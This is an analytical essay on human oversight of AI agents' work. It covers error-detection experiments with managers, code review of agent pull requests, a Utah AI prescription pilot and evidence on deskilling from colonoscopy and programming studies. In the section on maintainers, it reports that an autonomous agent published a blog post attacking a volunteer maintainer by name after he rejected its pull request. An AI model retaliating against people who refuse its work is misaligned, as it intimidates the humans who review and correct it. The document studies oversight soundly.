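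Workers may also have a reason to hide how much of their work comes from AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted it 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had. An employee with a usage target might therefore want AI use to show on the company's dashboard but not on the report. A colleague who doesn't know that an agent wrote the report may then not look for the errors that agents tend to make.

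There is also some evidence that workers check AI output critically. Workers in WalkMe's survey said they were spending more time verifying it, and only 9% trusted AI enough to use it for high-impact work, while 61% of executives trusted it for complex work. WalkMe did not separate workers who had to use AI from those who chose to. Time spent verifying is also a poor measure of the share of errors workers catch, because a worker can spend an hour on an agent's report and miss the error in it.

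Gong and colleagues measured queries and sales, Karunakaran and colleagues measured use and experimentation, and WalkMe asked about habits and trust. None of them measured whether people catch more or fewer errors when they have to use AI than when they choose to. Any claim that mandates worsen or improve oversight is therefore, for now, an inference from how people use the tools.

A company could use a rollout like MedTech's to test whether compulsory use changes how many of the AI's errors people correct. It would plant a known number of errors in the AI's work, make use compulsory in some branches earlier than in others, and count how many errors people corrected before and after the mandate. It would have to follow the same individuals, because a mandate brings in new users. If they catch fewer errors than the volunteers do, the average falls even if every volunteer is as careful as before.

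## Who reviews agent work they did not ask for?

Much agent output goes to people who neither chose the tool nor have a usage target to meet. A manager signs a budget that an agent drafted for her department, a senior engineer reviews a pull request from a colleague's agent, or a physician approves a prescription that an AI wrote. These people reviewed work before agents existed, so an employer can add agent output to their workload without creating a job or training anyone. Assigned reviewers also do the extra reading, while whoever starts the agent saves the time.

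The paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Better evidence exists on the narrower question of how many errors a reviewer finds in a single sitting.

### Managers who sign off on drafts

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in business documents and counted how many of the errors managers found. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, all of whom review such documents at least once a quarter. Of these, 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organization chart or a similar chart of who does which work. As an example, Wiles and colleagues imagine an agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and recommends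 whether to pay them, but it cannot release any money until a human manager signs.

About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The experiment randomly varied only the supposed author. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, some read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and some read that they came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

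Wiles and colleagues scored each manager in three ways:

precision = real errors flagged / everything flagged

recall = real errors flagged / all errors present

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the closest of the three measures to a catch rate. Managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's drafts had an average recall of 41%, even though they were senior and the task was familiar. About 70% of what they flagged was a real error. The time limit may have lowered recall, but managers often review under time pressure at work too.

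On average, the supposed author made no significant difference to any of the main results, but it did matter among managers whose companies already list agents on a chart.

| Managers whose companies list agents on a chart | When told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 44% | −7 points |
| Recall | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a second review that could cost them | 50% | +22 points |
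| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The figures come from a March 2026 draft marked preliminary. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a later version appeared in July with a slightly different title and still puts the fall in error detection at about 16%. That is the relative fall in F1, from 44% to about 37%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes the team's article in Harvard Business Review, gives 18% fewer errors found. The 18% may refer to recall, which fell by 7 points from a lower start than F1.

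Some retellings omit the condition under which the result holds. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, write that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", as if this applied to everyone. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, keeps the condition but also reports that managers were most careful with work from a human. In the draft, however, managers across the whole sample scored almost exactly the same with the human and tool labels.

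The subgroup result is also uncertain. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, each label had only about 60 of them. The label's effect on F1 differed by 8.4 points between companies with and without agents on a chart, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. Companies also choose whether to put agents on a chart. Those that do are larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers use AI more. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, the technology industry and daily AI use did not explain the pattern, but some other feature of these companies might.

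The descriptions differed in more than job title. Managers in the tool group had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, so a manager might have assumed it had proved itself. But Alex had also been there for six months, and managers checked his work no less well.

Managers at companies with agents on the org chart were more likely than others to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% versus 59%). Yet this was the group in which the "AI employee" label weakened checking, which is another reason not to rely on people's own reports of how carefully they check.

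### Can a second reviewer make up for the first?

Wiles explains the result by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they have started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may think Steve made it. In her view, managers who delegate to an AI employee feel the work is no longer theirs, so they pass on the checking too, "just kind of kicking it down the road," as she told HCAMag.

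The requests for a second review can also look more sensible than that. Nearly every manager asked for one when they risked nothing by asking, so Wiles and colleagues added a stake. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. The average manager had caught fewer than half, so asking was often the right decision. In companies with agents on a chart, the "AI employee" label made managers' requests match their performance more closely, partly because those managers had done worse, which made a request more likely to be right.

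Whether the extra requests make up for the missed errors depends on the second reviewer. Let *c* be the share of errors the first manager catches, *e* the chance that she asks for a second review, and *r* the share of the remaining errors that the second reviewer catches. If her decision to ask is unrelated to how many errors she missed, then

share of errors caught in the end = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *e* × *r*

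Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, the same rate as a manager in this group who thinks a tool wrote the drafts. With the tool label, the two reviewers catch 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.37, or about 49%. With the "AI employee" label, they catch 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.37, also about 49%, but the company pays for 72 second reviews per 100 drafts instead of 50. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the "AI employee" label lowers the total from 43% to 40%.

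The lower figure may be more realistic, because errors that one manager has missed are probably harder to find than average. The second reviewer is also assigned, is further from the work than the first, and may assume that the first has read it properly.

### Distrusting a colleague

Managers who review a colleague's AI-assisted work must also judge the colleague. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker examined this in six studies published in The Leadership Quarterly in 2026. Avi Blizovsky (2026) explains on the Hebrew science site Hayadan that five were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust another person and could gain or lose real money. In one of the games, trust was 68% without AI and 24% with it. The sixth study was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by graduate students.

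The penalty also appeared where employers allowed AI. Tangermann writes that supervisors still trusted AI users less where employers encouraged it, while Blizovsky reports that the effect there weakened until it was no longer statistically significant. Both could be describing the same small gap, since a real difference can be too small for a study to confirm. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that people in 13 earlier experiments, with over 5,000 participants, also tended to trust someone less who admitted to using AI.

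The supervisors were not judging the quality of the reports and had no errors to find, so their refusals don't show the skepticism that oversight needs. Suppose a supervisor receives 100 AI-assisted reports, 20 of which contain a serious error, and refuses 76 at random without reading them. On average, she refuses about 15 of the faulty reports and 61 of the 80 sound ones. Her catch rate is an excellent 76%, but about five of the 24 reports she accepts are faulty, the same one in five as in the original 100.

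A better measure of whether she can tell good reports from bad is

discrimination = share of faulty reports refused − share of sound reports refused

Hers is 76 − 76 = 0. The people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment scored about 60 − 6 = 54.

Distrust can still help if it makes a supervisor open a report she would otherwise have approved unread. It can also misdirect her attention. She may check every line of one employee's reports because that employee admitted to using AI, and skim those of a colleague who uses it just as much but doesn't say so.

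Managers don't seem especially skeptical of AI itself, either. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, connects this kind of result with "cognitive offloading", or letting a tool do one's thinking. Managers may trust AI when they use it themselves but distrust it when their staff do, though this is only a guess, because these are different people answering different questions.

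### Who reviews agents' code?

In software, the reviewer is usually either a colleague of the person who ran the agent or an open-source maintainer. Maintainers look after a project and decide which changes to accept. Many are unpaid, and anyone can send them work.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. Agents produced changes faster than people did, but projects accepted a smaller share of the agents' changes. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Projects accepted 84% of them, and merged 55% of the accepted ones without further revision.

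Agents have improved a good deal since then, so today's acceptance rates may well be higher. But like approval rates for permission prompts, they don't measure how many faulty changes reviewers catch. A quick acceptance may mean that the change was simple or that the reviewer didn't read it. Sometimes the person who ran the agent also accepts the change without anyone else looking at it.

A reviewer can do a lot of visible checking and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In the blog example, a reviewer might run every test and open ten posts in the new database.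 If all the comments on them were in plain English, she would feel sure that the move had worked without having checked any accented letters.

Companies that audit their reviewers therefore need more than activity logs. A log can show that a reviewer opened the diff, ran the tests and spent 40 minutes on them. To judge whether the review was any good, the company also has to know whether the diff contained a problem, which usually means planting one.

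### What maintainers do about the volume

Some maintainers have responded by accepting less work from outsiders. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said in mid-2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports to the project's security reward scheme had described a real vulnerability. At that rate, his team read about 20 reports for each real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying for such reports at the end of January 2026. The same month, the makers of the drawing software tldraw began automatically closing pull requests from outside contributors.

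Refusing all outside submissions saves the maintainers time and probably keeps out many errors. But like the supervisor's blanket distrust, it rejects good changes along with bad ones, including those from people who never used an agent. Better agents would make more of the submissions worth accepting, but someone would still have to read them to find out which ones.

Refusing an agent's work can also be unpleasant. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. The possibility of such an attack gives volunteer maintainers a reason to skip the last step of the catch rate, acting on what they have recognized, and they get nothing for taking that step. But one case doesn't show that maintainers are afraid to refuse agents.

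Companies can assign reviewers by rank instead. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed AI's role in the outages and said only one had involved AI tools. The episode is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code caused the outages, and no published figures show whether senior approval prevented further outages.

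Such a rule would bring in people who can recognize an error and have the authority to reject it. It could also weaken the first check, if junior engineers read their agents' code less carefully because a senior colleague will see it later. And a rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes depends on engineers admitting that they used AI, which delays their work and, if Meyers and his co-authors are right, makes their colleagues trust them somewhat less. A rule based on what the change could break would avoid that problem. The engineer who moves the company's blog would need approval to delete the old database whether or not an agent had written the command.

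### Physicians who approve an AI's prescriptions

Licensed professionals are a special case, because the law often allows only them to approve certain work. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians review its decisions less and less closely as the pilot goes on:

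- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The physician's power over prescriptions shrinks at each stage. At first she can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it. After patient 100 she can only correct it later, perhaps after the patient has started using the cream. After patient 500 she will never see most of the prescriptions. This may be reasonable for acne creams, which can do less damage than many other drugs, and it spares physicians from approving so many thousands of routine prescriptions that they stop reading them.

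A clean record over the first 100 patients would be weaker evidence than it sounds. If 3% of the AI's prescriptions were wrong and the physician recognized every error, the chance of a clean record would still be 0.97^100, or about 5%. If she recognized only half of the errors, an AI that was wrong 6% of the time would have the same chance. Mixing a few deliberately unsuitable prescriptions in with the real ones would test the physicians and make the first stage much more informative.

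The value of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose that the AI writes 200 prescriptions in a week, two of them wrong, and that the physician checks 20 at random. The chance that her sample contains at least one of the wrong ones is

1 − (180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 19%

If the problem persisted, she would probably come across it over several months. A sample is therefore a fair way to detect a recurring fault in the AI, but it does little for the patient who gets the wrong cream.

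### Blame without control

When a reviewer misses an error, people tend to ask why she didn't catch it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

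One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, but they had also relied on a panel that somebody else had designed, and it had misled them about a critical fact. A manager who approves an agent's work based on the agent's own summary is in a similar position.

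Wiles and colleagues point out that managers in their experiment who assigned more responsibility to ALEX-3 could not transfer any, since a company cannot discipline an AI and a court cannot hold it liable. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." A reviewer who believes this may check the work less, and learn only after something goes wrong that her employer holds her responsible.

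Wiles proposes that every agent have a human owner who answers for what it does. The bank BNY takes a similar approach to its "digital employees", and its chief information officer told Ferrazzi and Smith that accountability "always remains with our people." Naming an owner removes the uncertainty about who is responsible, and she may well check more carefully because she knows she will be blamed for mistakes. But naming her only decides in advance whom to blame if she has no more time, information or power to refuse than before.

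One way to tell fair responsibility from a moral crumple zone is to ask how many competent reviewers would have caught the same error. In the experiment, experienced managers with 20 minutes and five documents missed more than half of the errors, so an employer who punishes a manager for missing one under those conditions is mostly punishing bad luck. The Utah physician who checks 20 of 200 prescriptions can fairly be held responsible for those 20, but whoever decided that 20 were enough should be responsible for the rest.

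## Does working with AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Employers expect a reviewer to catch the errors a competent person would catch, but a reviewer may not stay competent if an agent does most of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In the process plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to a human operator, who mostly watched and took over when something went wrong.

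Taking over is harder than running the plant by hand every day, because it usually happens when something has already gone wrong. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new operating level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched for a few years may have lost that skill, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

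Bainbridge also doubted that lessons could replace practice, since people remember what they use often and learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

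Someone who supervises an agent can lose the skill to check its work, never acquire that skill, or lose track of what the agent has done. These are separate problems. Suppose an agent's script drops accented letters from a blog's comments. A developer who used to write such scripts may have forgotten the usual causes after two years of leaving them to an agent. A newcomer who has always used an agent may never have learned them. Both are examples of deskilling, which means losing a skill through lack of practice, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. A colleague may know the causes but have no idea which of the agent's scripts touched the comments. He has lost track of the work, and an hour's reading might fix that.

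### Can oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge. They also know less about the work's current state because they receive information about it instead of doing it. As agents improve, their remaining mistakes become rarer and harder to spot, while the overseer gets worse at spotting them.

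Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge had no reason to consider, though they don't measure it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a fluent summary, training may favor confident summaries that are easy to skim, making errors even harder for the next overseer to see.

Much depends on whether checking an agent's work is itself a form of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) treats skill as a balance between what people build up and what decays. A simple version is

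change in skill per year = *G* × (*h* + *r* × (1 − *h*)) − *L*

where *G* is what a year of doing all the work by hand adds, *L* is what a year without practice takes away, *h* is the share of the work done by hand, and *r* is how much checking teaches compared with doing. Suppose that *G* and *L* are both 10 points on an error-finding test, and that a developer does 30% of her work by hand and checks the rest. If checking teaches her nothing, she loses 7 points a year. If it teaches her half as much as doing the work, she loses 3.5, and if it teaches her just as much, she loses none. Someone who approves without reading presumably has an *r* close to zero. Nobody appears to have measured *r* for people who supervise agents.

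Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorize as they happen. They also cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity while people used a language model. That study had 54 participants writing essays, so it is weak evidence about supervising an agent.

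### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centers then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

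| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The 6-percentage-point fall in the detection rate is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The fall in adenomas found per colonoscopy is not significant, and the detection rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

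A before-and-after comparison measures only a total:

change in detection = change due to skill + change due to effort + change due to patients + change due to working conditions

The patients' median age did fall, from 62 to 59, and endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by ten points, the detection rate would fall by 0.10 × (35.6 − 14.8), or about 2 points. Age would explain the whole decline only if that share fell by about 29 points, which is unlikely given the median ages. The decline also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

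The researchers could not adjust for everything. Poland suspended its screening program on 1 January 2022, so the centers had room for more patients from the waiting list, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent on the examination. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, or the AI may have only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' own searching.

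Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have got used to the AI's markings and searched less carefully on days without them, which would lower their catch rate even if their ability to recognize what they saw was unchanged. The patient is no better off, but a doctor can correct a lapse in attention much faster than they can relearn a skill.

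In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that endoscopists may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They considered this harmful only where hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

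### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no significant decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a slightly different outcome from the Polish study's.

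| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the confidence interval allows a rate after AI of about 23% to 31%. The trial therefore shows no sign of deskilling, but it can't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. It is weaker evidence about the inexperienced group, because they were gaining experience throughout the study and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

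The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once endoscopists stop using AI, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But people who supervise agents generally keep using them, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish endoscopists.

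A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one because its endoscopists also performed colonoscopies both with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues write in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that detection did not decline, that they found no evidence of deskilling, and that the doctors who detected the most kept their improved performance when the AI was off. They too advise caution, since their study was observational. A clinical review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

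A better test would introduce the AI at different sites in a random order. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes such a rollout for tools that help people check work, with repeated tests of how well those people find errors unaided. As at MedTech, researchers could compare sites within the same month, so a national event such as the Polish suspension would affect all of them. This design would need a lot of data. In the paper's example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect one person's decline over one period.

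### Learning a programming library with and without AI

The evidence is stronger that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place, because researchers can assign beginners to learn with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) did this with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and half had an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

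The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI group was only about two minutes faster on average, which was not statistically significant. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people working without AI ran out of time.

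Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. They used screen recordings to sort most of the AI group by how each person had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
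| Had AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the 67% average of the group without AI. This doesn't show that AI does no harm if people stay curious, because it compares the better half of one group with the whole of another. The better half of the group without AI would also have scored above 67%. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the people who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, and those who kept asking AI to debug may have been struggling.

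Because participants were randomly assigned, the study shows that access to AI lowered scores in this setting. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the gap would last. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) predicts a larger effect from agents such as Claude Code, which require less from the user than a chat window does. Anthropic has no commercial reason to exaggerate this effect.

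In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, a problem METR's second trial also had. Shen and Tamkin then recruited from a different platform and used screen recordings to check that people complied.

### Evidence from students and other professions

Studies of students are generally consistent with the coding trial. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes several of them. In a mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in practice sessions but worse on a later test without it. A tutoring version that gave guidance largely removed the harm. Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. Rani and colleagues came closest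 to testing oversight. Over four weeks, people judged claims with AI's help and then judged new claims immediately afterward. Their accuracy on the new claims declined from week to week.

How people use AI seems to matter in these studies too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI at the start and end of the experiment, and could ask AI for help in between. Those who used AI in place of their own reasoning tended to improve less. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to think about what they were handing over to AI. People who received it scored close to, but no better than, a group that had never had AI.

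There are few comparable studies of working professionals, and they don't all agree. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those with conventional training. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced this result. But it is plausible that trainees learn what polyps look like from a tool that points them out, whereas developers can use a tool that writes code without thinking about the code themselves.

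Radiation clinics provide a less favorable example. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes staff who used AI to plan cancer treatment and came to feel their intuition was getting rusty. The researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, who work out radiation doses, to make a plan from scratch without AI, and reported a decline in both planning and quality-checking. This is very weak evidence, because the exercise was informal and had so few participants and no comparison group. But it looked at quality-checking, which is the skill an overseer needs and which few other studies of professionals examine.

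### Losing track of the work

A highly skilled overseer can still lose track of what an agent has built. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) explains that researchers have started to call this comprehension debt when it affects one developer and cognitive debt when it affects a team. As with a financial debt, the developer saves effort now but has to make it up later, when something breaks and nobody understands the code.

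Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described teams that knowingly accepted working code before anyone could explain it or change it safely. Some then passed bugs back to the agent, because "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it." This may well fix the bug, but the team then relies on the agent's account of its own mistake, with only the tests as an independent check.

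These accounts show that the problem exists but not how common or severe it is. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that studies of how well developers understand particular pieces of software remain rare, and one that it cites had 16 participants. A company could test its developers' understanding fairly easily by asking them what their agents changed last week and comparing the answers with the logs.

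### Anthropic's staff on supervising Claude

Some of the people who build these tools worry about losing their own skills. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. The company calls this problem a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken.

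One employee said they worry "much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about losing the skills for their own sake. Another said that people who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the system works, because they read a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant. They miss out on this when Claude goes straight to the problem. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and said only someone with experience would have recognized it as a bad idea.

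Others were less concerned. One said that trying out ideas faster had helped them learn, and another was sure their skills were declining but thought they could regain them if needed. A few engineers compared the change to earlier moves to higher-level programming languages, which spared most programmers from managing a computer's memory by hand. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because programmers could stop checking memory once the new languages handled it reliably, but people still have to check what agents do.

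These are opinions, and nobody tested the employees' skills. Their answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The survey also dates from August 2025, when agents needed more help than they do now. Some employees already practiced without Claude occasionally to maintain their skills.

### Who keeps the skill?

If lack of practice weakens skill, the people who delegate the most work to AI should lose the most. Surveys and usage records show that some people delegate much more than others, but no study has followed the same people over time to see whether those who delegate more get worse at finding an agent's errors. A single test could miss such a loss if heavy users were more skilled to begin with. Suppose a heavy user's score on an error-finding test falls from 80 to 65, while an occasional user's stays at 60. The heavy user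 has lost skill but still scores higher. This is one reason why experts' success with Claude Code doesn't show that they are keeping their skills.

Newcomers whose employers require them to use AI may never learn to check its work. The coding trial supports part of this claim, since people assigned to use AI learned less. But the trial lasted about an hour, and participants could decide how much to rely on the assistant. A junior developer with a usage target might rely on it more, but might also learn from colleagues and later mistakes. No study has compared how newcomers develop over months or years with and without a mandate.

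Some newcomers may not get the chance to learn on the job. In The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says that the company now hires more very experienced people because their intuition has become more valuable. This makes sense for one company, but if most employers did the same, they would all depend on skills learned before agents existed, as Bainbridge's plants depended on skills learned before automation.

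Competitive programming suggests how selection and practice may interact. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that doesn't enforce any ban on AI. Users whose work showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had also qualified for major contests where AI is forbidden. The paper's explanation is that these contests select for people who use AI alongside practice rather than instead of it. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it, and the paper studies competitors rather than people who supervise AI. But if the explanation is right, two developers can produce equally good work with AI even though only one of them has the skill to check it.

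People who decline to use AI presumably keep the skill because they still do the work by hand, but nobody has tested whether they find more of an agent's errors. They don't start agent runs themselves, so their skill helps catch agents' errors only if someone assigns them to review other people's runs. As reviewers, they would have recent practice in the work but little experience of how agents go wrong.

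## Does either group supply skeptical and competent oversight?

A person who distrusts agents but has little skill may stop as many harmful actions as a skilled developer who likes them. The catch rate doesn't distinguish these two people, because it leaves out the sound actions each of them blocks. Researchers can distinguish them with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

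### Suspicion and skill

The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of harmful actions that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless actions that they flag. Each action looks more or less suspicious to the overseer, who flags everything above a personal threshold. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent and some harmless ones look alarming. If suspiciousness follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of action, then

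sensitivity: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion: c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures skill as the distance between the two curves. It is zero for someone who flags harmful and harmless actions equally often, like the supervisor who refuses 76% of reports without reading them. The criterion measures reluctance to flag, so it is negative for a suspicious person and positive for someone who needs a lot of convincing.

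In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful.

| | Distrustful novice | Skilled but less suspicious expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 2.17 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 396 of 990 | about 50 of 990 |

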